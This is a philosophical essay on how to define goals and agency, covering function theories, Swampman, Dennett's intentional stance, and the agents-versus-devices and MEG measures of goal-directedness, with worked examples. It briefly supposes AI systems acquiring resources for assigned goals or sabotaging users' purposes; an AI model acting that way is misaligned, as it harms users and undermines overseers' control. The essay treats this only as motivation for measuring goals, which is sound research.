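In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse published several counterexamples to Wright's analysis of functions. In one of them, a hose carrying chlorine gas springs a leak in a laboratory. A scientist notices the leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function. In another, a man's obesity keeps him from exercising, and he remains obese because he doesn't exercise. Koons discusses a similar case, in which ice keeps a crevice in a rock open and is there because the crevice is open.

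Some philosophers respond by adding a condition about welfare, since neither ice nor a leak can be better or worse off. Koons instead requires that a system's functions largely support one another, and that things of its kind exist partly because of this harmony. An animal's organs meet this requirement, unlike a lump of ice.

The action cut excludes the leak and the ice without reference to welfare or harmony. If the scientist wears a gas mask, the leak no longer affects whether he stays conscious, but it will still last if he faints for some other reason and end if he doesn't. Similarly, if someone wedges the crevice with a steel bar, ice will still form when the bar holds the crevice open and not when the crevice is closed. The leak and the ice respond to these conditions whether or not they help to cause them, just as the rainwater responds to the depth of the gullies. Treating the leak's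 persistence as a policy is admittedly a stretch, since the leak happens only once.

Koons also discusses an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a Nazi-like regime breeds a persecuted minority to make a gene that damages their sight universal among them. The gene is there because it damages sight, so Wright's analysis implies that this is its function. Koons replies that such a function conflicts with the carriers' other functions. The causal definition suggests a more direct answer, that the breeding programme is goal-directed but the goal is not the carriers' own. If the gene had not damaged sight, the breeders would have selected a different one, but the carriers would not have behaved any differently.

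### Functions that depend on history

Wright's "because" does not specify the cause. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that it must lie in the past, so that the present B occurs because earlier instances of B brought about G. According to Koons, Wright rejected this amendment, and Millikan replied that he had not explained how a truth about the present case could cause anything else in the present. Koons sides with Wright. In his view, the tendency of things like X to bring about Z is a general fact about how the world works, and such facts can help explain why something is there.

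The example of the algorithm and the levers partly supports both Koons and Millikan. As Koons would expect, the payout rule is a general fact that exists before any particular pull. But it can influence the algorithm's policy only through earlier pulls and rewards, which are the kind of history Millikan requires. The graph omits this history once the modeller merges the rounds.

On Millikan's account, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and it exists because they performed it. Manufacturers copy thermostats that have kept rooms warm, so keeping rooms warm is an ordinary thermostat's function. A prototype has no predecessors, but Millikan allows it to derive a function from whatever produced it. A policy produced by training could also have a derived function. The leak in the hose has neither kind of function, because it is not a copy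 of earlier leaks and nothing produced it as a means to an end.

An account based on history can explain malfunction. A thermostat connected to a cooling unit still has the function of keeping the room warm, but fails to perform it. If we apply the causal definition to the thermostat alone, we can conclude only that it does not adapt. However, Koons points out that the historical account makes functions too hard to gain and to lose. It implies that a new adaptation has no function the first time it helps an animal, and that the sightless eyes of cave fish still have the function of seeing.

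The philosopher Justin Garson argues that copying is not essential for something to have a function. According to a review of his book *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he bases functions on differential retention, in which some items last longer than others because of what they do. Trial-and-error learning is one example, so on this view the behaviour of a frozen policy could have a function because training retained whatever earned reward. But hard pebbles on a beach also outlast soft ones, and few people would say that their hardness has a function. Garson requires the items to belong to a population, which the review describes as a way to handle some potentially damning counterexamples.

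### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and talks to Davidson's friends as Davidson would have. Davidson used the story to argue that thoughts depend on history, since Swampman cannot recognise friends he has never met. On Millikan's account, Swampman's heart has no function, because it was not reproduced from earlier hearts and resembles them only by accident.

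The causal definition counts Swampman as an agent immediately, because he would take another road home if someone told him that a bridge on his route had collapsed. A thermostat assembled by a storm is not an agent under this definition, because it does not adapt and the storm would not have assembled a different one if the heater had been a cooling unit. The definition therefore depends on a system's history only when the system cannot adapt by itself.

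| System | Adapts by itself | Its origin would have adapted | Has functions because of its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-made thermostat | no | yes | yes |
| Thermostat assembled by a storm | no | no | no |
| Frozen policy | no | yes | yes |
| Ordinary person | yes | yes | yes |
| Swampman | yes | no | no |

In these examples, a system has functions because of its origin exactly when its origin would have adapted, whether or not the system itself adapts. Swampman's blink protects his eye, but it is an automatic reflex that no selection process shaped, so it has no goal under either kind of definition. If he learns to shield his eyes with his hand because sand keeps blowing into them, that behaviour does have a goal, which he has acquired since the lightning struck.

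Some people find it absurd that two identical bodies could differ in whether their hearts are for pumping blood. Others think such an improbable story should not count against a theory of actual hearts. The story is less of a problem for a definition of behaviour, since Swampman will soon do things for the sake of their outcomes under every definition in the table.

### What triggers a behaviour and what structured the system

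In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished between the triggering cause of a behaviour and its structuring cause. When a room cools and the heating comes on, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever set up the system so that a fall in temperature turns on the heating, such as an electrician connecting the thermostat to the boiler. In a mechanised graph, the triggering cause influences the action through an ordinary arrow between object-level variables, while the structuring cause influences the action's mechanism.

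The distinction helps explain why people disagree about the thermostat. Some say it turns on the heating because the room is cold. They are describing a trigger, which can be true even if the thermostat has no goal. Others say it turns on the heating to warm the room. They are explaining why it has that rule, so they have to mention a designer or an installer.

Dretske thought that a system acts for its own reasons only if its own learning created the link between what it detects and what it does. If a rat presses a bar when a tone sounds because pressing has brought it food in the past, the rat has a reason to press. A moth's response to light comes from its genes, and a thermostat's wiring comes from an electrician, so neither has a reason of its own.

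This suggests a difference between the thermostat and the frozen policy, which Kenton and colleagues treat alike. A rat that could no longer learn would still press the bar for the reason it had acquired. Training likewise adjusted the very numbers that determine a frozen policy, whereas no part of a thermostat went through training. But the rat's capacity to learn is part of the rat, while a policy's training algorithm is usually a separate program that engineers may leave out when they deploy the policy. It is debatable whether training is the policy's own learning or something that engineers did to it. Either way, training can explain what the policy does now without enabling it to cope with a new change.

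### Goals that come from staying alive

Some philosophers and biologists trace a system's goals to its present needs. A bacterium survives only as long as its activity keeps rebuilding it, so some outcomes are good or bad for it now, whatever its ancestors did. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, to be an active source of its interactions with them, and to regulate those interactions according to norms that come from its own continued existence.

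In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) make a similar argument about functions, which they ground in the current organisation of a self-maintaining system. A heart keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the living body maintains the heart. The heart is therefore still there because it pumps. This satisfies Wright's formula without mentioning ancestors, so Swampman's heart would have a function almost at once.

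In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) argues that theories of this kind are too liberal and that three attempts to avoid the problem fail. Boorse's obese man illustrates the problem, because his obesity helps to maintain itself through its effects on his body. Mossio and colleagues require a self-maintaining system to have different parts that depend on one another. This requirement excludes the ice in the crevice, but it may not exclude the obesity, because the man's body has such parts.

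López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate goal-directedness from agency. They define goal-directedness as maintenance biased towards the system's own viability. An agent must also anticipate, using its own organisation to adjust its exchanges with its surroundings in light of possible futures. They consider stability too weak a criterion, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable. They list the 2009 paper among accounts that rely too much on stability, which seems unfair because that paper requires an agent's norms to come from its own existence.

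On self-maintenance accounts, a machine with an assigned goal does not have a goal of its own. A chess program continues to exist when it loses a game, so only its users have a stake in whether it wins. Success can affect a machine's survival, since owners throw away faulty thermostats and developers delete policies that score badly, but in these cases the owners and developers maintain the machine. López-Díaz and Gershenson require an autonomous system to regenerate the constraints that keep it going, and a machine that rebuilt its own parts might meet that requirement. They do not think an internally generated purpose is enough to distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

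Self-maintenance and adaptation don't always coincide. The biochemist Julius Adler found in the 1960s that *E. coli* bacteria swim towards some chemicals they can't use as food. A bacterium therefore doesn't change its policy when a chemical that attracts it stops being nourishing, though over many generations its descendants might. The bacterium itself seeks nourishment on a self-maintenance account, but on the causal definition it does so only if its evolution is considered part of the system.

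Conversely, a person on hunger strike may skilfully adapt her tactics to achieve a political outcome, even though the strike could kill her. Defenders of self-maintenance can say that she is maintaining a social identity instead of her body. But if that is enough for her to have goals of her own, they need to explain why an AI system that maintains its role as an assistant does not have them too.

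For safety, the origin of a goal matters less than whether the system adapts to pursue it, since a system may acquire resources to reach a goal that someone else assigned.

### Policies that adapt without retraining

Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy will not "in general" be an agent by itself. The qualification is necessary because some policies adapt while they are running. Consider a program that pulls one of two levers ten times in each session. It tries the left lever, then the right, and spends the remaining eight pulls on whichever paid more, choosing the left if they paid the same. If the left lever pays 1 and the right pays 0, it collects

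1 + 0 + 8 = 9

If someone swaps the payouts before the session, it collects 0 + 1 + 8 = 9. A frozen policy that always pulls the left lever would collect 10 with the original payouts and 0 with the swapped ones.

The program's code stays the same, but whether its policy changes depends on what counts as a round. If a round is a whole session, the policy is always to try both levers and repeat the better one. The later pulls respond to the results of the earlier ones, just as the mouse responds to the cheese when it can see it. If a round is one of the last eight pulls, the policy is either "pull left" or "pull right", and the payouts determine which. There is then an arrow from the mechanism for the payout to the mechanism for the choice. This arrow passes the action cut, because the program would settle on the left lever whenever both levers paid the same, however much they paid.

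On the shorter view, the two trial pulls serve as training, so part of the process that creates the current rule takes place inside the running program, after it has gone into use. Kenton and colleagues distinguish mechanisms from object-level variables by what stays fixed within a round, but the modeller chooses how long a round is. The same choice arises for people. Someone who learns to drive on the other side of the road is using a capacity for learning that evolution gave her if the round is her lifetime, but is following a new rule if it is a single journey.

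Learning within a session also has limits. If someone swaps the payouts after the third pull, the program continues with the wrong lever until the session ends. It also fails if a faulty display shows the larger payout as the smaller one, because it can't change how it learns from the display. A programmer would have to rewrite or retrain the program to handle either change. The program can adapt by itself to the changes its designers prepared it for, but it can adapt to others only through the process that creates it.

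When a system follows instructions, the adaptation may also come from its user. Suppose a language model controls the heater and has been asked to keep the room at 20 °C. A user tells it that the heater now cools the room, and the model infers that it should switch the unit on when the room is too warm. If the user had supplied that rule directly, the model would behave the same way, but the user would have done the adapting, as the designer does for a thermostat.

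An investigator can separate these cases by describing the effects of the model's actions without recommending a response, then changing the description and checking whether the model changes its rule appropriately. Experiments would have to show whether trained models pass this test. A model that passes still takes its target from the user's request, and would pursue 25 °C if asked. The user is therefore part of the creation process that gave the model its goal, although the model can adapt to a different heater without help.

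## Behaviourist definitions: a goal as a predictor of behaviour

Under a behaviourist definition, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict its behaviour. The definition starts from records of what the system does. Someone who finds a trained policy running on a server can collect these records without knowing who trained it, or how it would have turned out if its actions had had different effects.

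### The intentional stance

The idea comes from Dennett, who distinguished three "stances" that people take when they predict what something will do. From the physical stance, they use the laws of physics and what they know about the thing's make-up. From the design stance, they assume it will work as its maker intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict it will do whatever best serves those wants.

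Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the neural network from the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. This network no longer learns and only reacts to the board, so by itself it would generally not be an agent on Kenton and colleagues' definition.

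For Dennett, to have beliefs and goals is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts. A mouse can want cheese even if no part of its brain explicitly represents that desire. Dennett still considers goals real. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern in some data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every data point, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

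Rajcic and Søgaard emphasise that if successful prediction is all that counts, several interpretations of the same behaviour can be equally valid. A reason is then the best explanation someone could give for an action, and it need not be something inside the system that caused the action. Kenton and colleagues want the reason to make a difference to the action, but MacDermott and colleagues stay closer to Dennett and ask only how useful the reason is for prediction.

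### Any behaviour maximises something

A definition based on prediction has to limit which goals an investigator may propose. Goals are usually represented as utility functions, often on the basis of "coherence arguments". Suppose someone would pay a penny to swap coffee for tea, another penny to swap tea for cocoa, and another to swap cocoa for coffee. They can end up with the drink they started with and three pennies less. The arguments generalise from such cases to claim that anyone who does not act as if maximising the expected value of some utility function is following a strategy that another strategy beats.

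The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that this conclusion excludes very little. A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history, although nobody would call the robot goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that, whatever an agent has done, some utility function rates that history above all others.

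Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence nevertheless pushes advanced AI towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. Even if she is right about how AI systems will develop, a definition still needs a way to exclude the robot. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound and suggests excluding the robot by asking whether a system is worth modelling as a maximiser.

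The twitching robot is not worth modelling in this way. A list of ten movements, each left or right, takes ten bits. A utility function that rewards exactly those movements must contain the same list, so it also takes at least ten bits, and it does not predict the eleventh movement. "The mouse goes to the cheese" is also a hypothesis about a utility function, but it takes the same few words whether the mouse makes ten choices or ten thousand.

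Orseau and colleagues build this idea into their method by giving complicated goals less weight. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the investigator exclude the system's own actions from what its goal can be about. The robot's twitches then count as evidence of a goal only if they bring about something else. A third option is to change the robot's circumstances and check whether the same utility function still fits its behaviour. This works only in combination with one of the other two, because a function that rewards the twitches themselves will fit in any circumstances.

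### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a system. If it is a "device", the simplest way to describe it is by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. If it is an "agent", the simplest way is by what it optimises. They give each hypothesis a probability of one half at the start and update by Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

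They find the probability of the behaviour given "device" by averaging over many possible rules. For "agent", they average over many possible goals and over how often an agent with each goal makes mistakes.

In the most general version, each rule or goal is a computer program, and every extra bit of length halves its weight. This causes a difficulty because a device's program can itself contain a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the fixed length of the planner, however long the record of behaviour. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length to compensate. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends partly on how an observer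 trades off length against computing time, which they accept, since they call their definition relative.

They tested a simpler version in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle responds only to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Under the agent hypothesis, it heads for one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to each of six paths, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

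| Path | Device | Agent | Better hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

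The difference of 6.85 for the direct route to the magenta balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of "agent". The roundabout route to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's behaviour, because the balloon is so hard to reach that the triangle would be unlikely to get there by reacting to walls.

The last two rows show that the result depends heavily on which hypotheses are compared. The score of 30.30 comes from a version of the agent hypothesis that allows the goal to change. If the goal has to stay fixed, the score is 92.14, and the same path looks like a device's. The random path has a 0.92 probability of being a device's, even though neither hypothesis predicts it well, because the method compares only those two.

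### Do more observations help?

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. First, if a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, every description of its policy is already very short and a goal can't make it shorter. Second, because the method considers only what a system actually does, it may classify something as an agent when it behaves optimally by accident, as the rock in the pipe does.

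It is natural to reply that the investigator should collect more data. The formulas that Orseau and colleagues used for the grid can show whether this would work in the simpler case of the mouse. Suppose first that the mouse chooses left or right without seeing the cheese, which is usually on the right. Described as a device, it has some fixed probability of going right. Described as an agent that wants cheese, it has some fixed probability of making the better choice, which is also to go right. The formulas treat every value of these probabilities as equally likely beforehand. If the mouse goes right k times in T trials, both hypotheses give its particular sequence of choices the probability

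k! (T − k)! / (T + 1)!

The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at 0.5, no matter how many trials the investigator records or what the mouse does in them. The first objection is correct in this case.

The result is different if the mouse sees the cheese before it chooses. A device now needs one probability for when the cheese is on the left and another for when it is on the right, while an agent still needs only one. If the cheese is on each side in n trials and the mouse always goes to it, the probability of these choices is 1/(n + 1)² for a device and 1/(2n + 1) for an agent.

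| Trials | P(agent), cheese hidden | P(agent), cheese visible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

More observations thus answer the first objection if the system meets situations in which its goal calls for different actions.

They make the second problem worse. If a magnet happens to lie under the cheese in every trial, a toy mouse with an iron nose will always roll to the cheese, so its record will be the same as the real mouse's. After 100 trials, the investigator will be 96% confident that the toy is an agent, and further trials of the same kind will increase that confidence.

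An experiment can correct the mistake. Suppose that after ten ordinary trials, the experimenter installs a belt that carries the mouse or toy to the side opposite the one it heads for. Anything whose goal is the cheese should now head away from it. The real mouse learns to do so, but the toy still heads for the magnet. If we add ten trials with the belt, leaving out those in which the mouse was still learning, and allow devices to respond to the belt as well as to the cheese, the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 0.98, while the probability that the toy is one falls from 0.77 to about 1 in 3,000.

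So Bayes' rule can give the right answer about accidental success if someone changes the effects of the system's actions, as Kenton and colleagues do in their test.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a proposed utility function predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. It does not compare agents with devices.

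Even a mouse that wants cheese makes mistakes, so predicting that a system always makes the best choice would be too strict. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of predictions, one for each level of success the system could have. For each level, they select the policy with the most entropy, meaning the most random, among those that achieve that level on average. This choice avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it pursues the goal.

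For a single choice, these policies have a simple form. The probability of taking action d after observing s is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × EU(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′, s))

where EU(d, s) is the expected utility of d, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely. As β increases, the policy chooses better actions more often, and as it goes to infinity, the policy makes only the best choices. With a negative β, it prefers worse actions. Costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones when β is positive, whereas Orseau and colleagues treat all mistakes alike.

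A system that makes several choices in a row needs to consider what it will do later. If the consequences of each action depend only on the current state, as in what is called a Markov decision process, the investigator can start from the last choice and work backwards. In place of EU, each earlier action then gets the value

Q_t = expected value of [U_t + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1})]

where U_t is the utility received at step t and the sum runs over the actions available at the next step. The second term equals the average of the next step's values under the softened policy, plus the entropy of its choice at that step divided by β. When β is positive, the entropy acts as a bonus for keeping the choice random. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in these problems, exactly one policy has the most entropy for each level of expected utility, and that it has this form.

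The score of an actual policy π is then

MEG(π) = max over β of the expected value, under π, of Σ [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/m)]

where m is the number of available actions and the sum runs over all the choices. The first logarithm measures how well the softened policy predicts a choice, and the second how well a random guess does.

Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and there is no ice. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The softened policy goes to the cheese with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β)). This equals 0.8 when exp(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

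| β | Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Average log probability | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| log 2 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.82 | −0.13 |

The best prediction averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A higher β would lower the score because the investigator would be more confident in predictions that turn out wrong. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, since the investigator can predict its behaviour almost perfectly with a large enough β.

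MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is following a goal-directed policy instead of choosing at random. If the mouse goes to the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, the mouse's 20 choices are about 47 times as probable under the softened policy as under random guessing. This ratio is the exponential of 20 times the score per choice.

An algorithm can find the best β by repeatedly comparing the average utility of the real system with that of the softened policy. It raises β if the real system gets more utility and lowers β if it gets less. The mouse gets an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the algorithm stops when the softened policy also gets 0.6. This works because the accuracy of the prediction, as a function of β, has no local maximum lower than its global maximum.

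### What the score guarantees

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged, because the most random policy at each level of success stays the same and only the number attached to the level changes. This is desirable, since the units of utility are arbitrary. An older method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, lacks this property if it is applied directly to a given utility function. MacDermott and colleagues show that for a mouse that always goes to the cheese, doubling the utilities changes the average log probability the method assigns to its actions from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse behaves the same way.

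The score is never negative, because β = 0 is always available and does exactly as well as chance. It is at most the sum of log m over all the choices, and the system reaches this maximum if its policy is uniquely best or uniquely worst. For ten choices among four actions, the maximum is 10 × log 4, or about 13.9. A high score may therefore reflect only a long task with many options, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

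MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot influence. If nothing the system does affects the utility, all its policies achieve the same utility. The most random of these policies is to choose purely at random, so the goal can't predict the system's behaviour better than chance.

The property that makes the units irrelevant also allows multiplication by a negative number, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, the same as one that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be accidental, and that persistent avoidance isn't accidental either. They mention an alternative score that is negative whenever the system does worse than a random policy. Telling whether an AI system is serving its user's purposes or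 sabotaging them requires that version, or at least the sign of β.

### Unknown goals and the CliffWorld experiments

An investigator may suspect that a recommender is trying to change its users' opinions but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on users' opinions. For the cheese, there are only three distinct cases, in which getting it has higher, lower or the same utility as not getting it. For more complicated outcomes, they represent the utility function by a neural network and train it together with β. Training may not find the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

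They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square up. It gets a reward of 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, policies usually chose the best move but departed from it more often as a parameter ε increased from 0.1 to 0.9. The "known" scores use the actual reward, and the "unknown" scores use the best utility function the neural network found.

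| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the policies become more random. The known-utility score is already very low at 0.1, compared with 37.8 for an optimal policy with a one-square goal in the other experiment. This is probably because a softened policy rarely makes serious mistakes, such as stepping towards the cliff, while these policies make mistakes however serious they are. Even one very improbable step greatly lowers a prediction's accuracy, so only a small β fits. The score therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as the number.

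In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four and measured an optimal policy for each width.

| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They conclude that the known-utility score falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well at an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence of a goal. This explanation fits the first three rows, but it doesn't account for the score rising again at four squares. Chance variation between runs can't explain the rise either, because the calculation for a known utility involves no randomness.

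The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest part of the goal. The policy therefore looks strongly directed at those few squares, even when the reward treats the other goal squares as equally good. The first row also shows that training can fail to reach the maximum score. If the network can represent the actual reward, the best score over many utility functions should be at least the score for that reward, but the average unknown-utility score is 34.3 and the score for the actual reward is 37.8.

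### Comparison with the causal definition

MEG gives a mouse that goes to the cheese 60% of the time a lower score than one that goes 80% of the time. The causal definition gives only a yes or a no, and its correctness theorem assumes that agents always make the best choice. MacDermott and colleagues count MEG's graded score as an advantage, since Dennett also thought agency comes in degrees. The advantage is smaller if one measures how quickly and how widely a system adapts, as described earlier. MEG also doesn't separate goal-directedness from success, so a mouse that wants cheese but is too clumsy to do better than chance scores zero.

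MEG is much easier to apply. A researcher can calculate it for a frozen policy without retraining the policy or giving it time to adapt. However, records of behaviour are not enough on their own, because the researcher must also try other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but they warn that the calculation may be infeasible for large problems.

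MEG's greatest weakness is that it describes behaviour only under the conditions where it was measured. This can be misleading, as the software mouse from the previous section shows. With the original ice, aiming at the cheese is always the better choice, so the frozen policy scores 0.69. With the reversed ice, aiming at the cheese is always the worse choice, but the policy still scores 0.69 because MEG treats perfect avoidance like perfect pursuit.

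MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might solve this problem. One way is to pool trials on the original and reversed ice and fit a single β to all of them. The frozen policy makes the better choice in half the trials and the worse one in the other half, so β = 0 fits best and the score is zero. A mouse that learned to aim away from the cheese on the reversed ice would score 0.69 per choice.

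If the modeller lists four possible sizes and only the rock's size fits the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score of log 4, or about 1.39, for blocking the water. When the same procedure covers four equally common pipes that each need a different size, the rock scores zero. Pooling in this way produces a graded version of the causal test, but it loses some of MEG's convenience because the investigator again has to decide which changes to try and whether the system could know about them.

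MacDermott and colleagues also note that, without interventions, two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and therefore spend their time in different parts of the environment. A utility function may also predict behaviour well only because it happens to match the real goal in the conditions tested, as with the lamp over the cheese. AI researchers study such cases as goal misgeneralisation.

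The two definitions also differ in whether they distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. Investigators can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal in a system's earlier effects, without following its effects indefinitely. But the result also means that MEG can't separate the icy mouse's interest in the right-hand square from its interest in cheese, whereas Kenton and colleagues' outcome cut can.

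### The absent cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG with several variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese. No policy gets any cheese, so all policies are equally good, and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

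The no-influence result answers this, because the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese and so scores zero for wanting cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they are equal because none of them provides any evidence of the goal. The score is the improvement on a random guess, so it would be a mistake to read zero as a perfect score whenever nothing higher is possible.

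The example does show that MEG can miss a goal. A hungry mouse might search an empty grid square by square, and its MEG for wanting cheese would still be zero. This is a prediction-based version of Scheffler's problem of the missing goal. The investigator could test the mouse in a grid that sometimes contains cheese, or measure how strongly it is directed towards visiting squares it has not yet searched. Both tests rely on evidence other than the mouse's success at getting cheese in the empty grid.

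In Rajcic and Søgaard's second case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say the no-influence result may or may not apply, depending on what it means to affect a utility function. The result covers graphs in which no chain of arrows leads from the choice to the utility. A modeller might well draw such a chain here, since the mouse's choice affects where it goes next, and the result would then not apply as stated.

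The reasoning behind the theorem still works, however. If every route ends in the black hole and the utility depends only on ending there, all policies have the same expected utility, so the softened policy is random for every β and the score is zero. If the utility also depends on how soon the mouse falls in, and one route is quicker, the choice of route affects the expected utility and the score can be positive. The two results concern different questions about the mouse, so the difference between them is not a defect.

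They also consider a stone in place of the mouse. A stone has only one possible action, so its score can't be above zero, since log 1 = 0. But if a modeller wrongly lists "move to the cheese" as a second option, the stone never takes that option and so scores 0.69, like a mouse that always avoids cheese. The modeller therefore needs to know what a system can do before calculating its score.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more serious difficulty by adding a second mouse. They argue that because each mouse's best choice may depend on the other's, goal-directedness becomes too hard to compute. An investigator can avoid the computation by treating the second mouse's settled policy as part of the first one's surroundings, but this can give the wrong answer. In the example of the leader who commits to action B, the follower settles on R, and the leader would then get more from T. An investigator who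 took the follower's policy as fixed would therefore find that the leader always makes the worse choice. The leader would get the maximum score with a negative β, as if it were trying to get the lower payoff.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these and other problems that a score such as MEG measures only how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Such a score does measure fit, as a follower of Dennett would agree, but how well a model fits can itself be a matter of fact, so it doesn't follow that the score isn't objective. Two investigators who use the same variables, options and utility function will both give the 80% mouse a score of 0.19, regardless of their opinions about mice. They may disagree about which variables to use, and Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency is relative to such a choice.

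Investigators who agree on all this may still disagree about whether the mouse has a goal. A lookup table that made the same choices would get the same score, so someone who thinks a goal must play a role inside the system will want to know how the mouse makes its choices.

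## Functional definitions by inner role, and what reliable adaptation requires inside

A goal, defined by its inner role, is a state inside the system that does a particular job, whatever the state's history. A mouse that always aims to the right may expect to find cheese there, may be repeating a move that once brought it cheese, or may be reading the word "right" from a stored list. Because the inner workings differ, the mouse need not have a goal in all three cases.

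### Beliefs, desires and internal search

On the standard theory of action, which owes its modern form largely to Davidson, a person acts when a desire for an outcome and a belief about how to bring it about together cause the person's movements. The desire and the belief have different roles, so either can change without the other. Suppose a mouse that has learned to aim right for cheese eats some cheese elsewhere and falls ill. If it aims right because it wants cheese and believes that aiming right leads to cheese, losing the desire is enough to make it stop on the next trial. A mouse that repeats whatever brought a reward will keep aiming right until the cheese it gets in the box also makes it ill. Given enough trials, both mice change their rule, so the causal definition can count both as agents.

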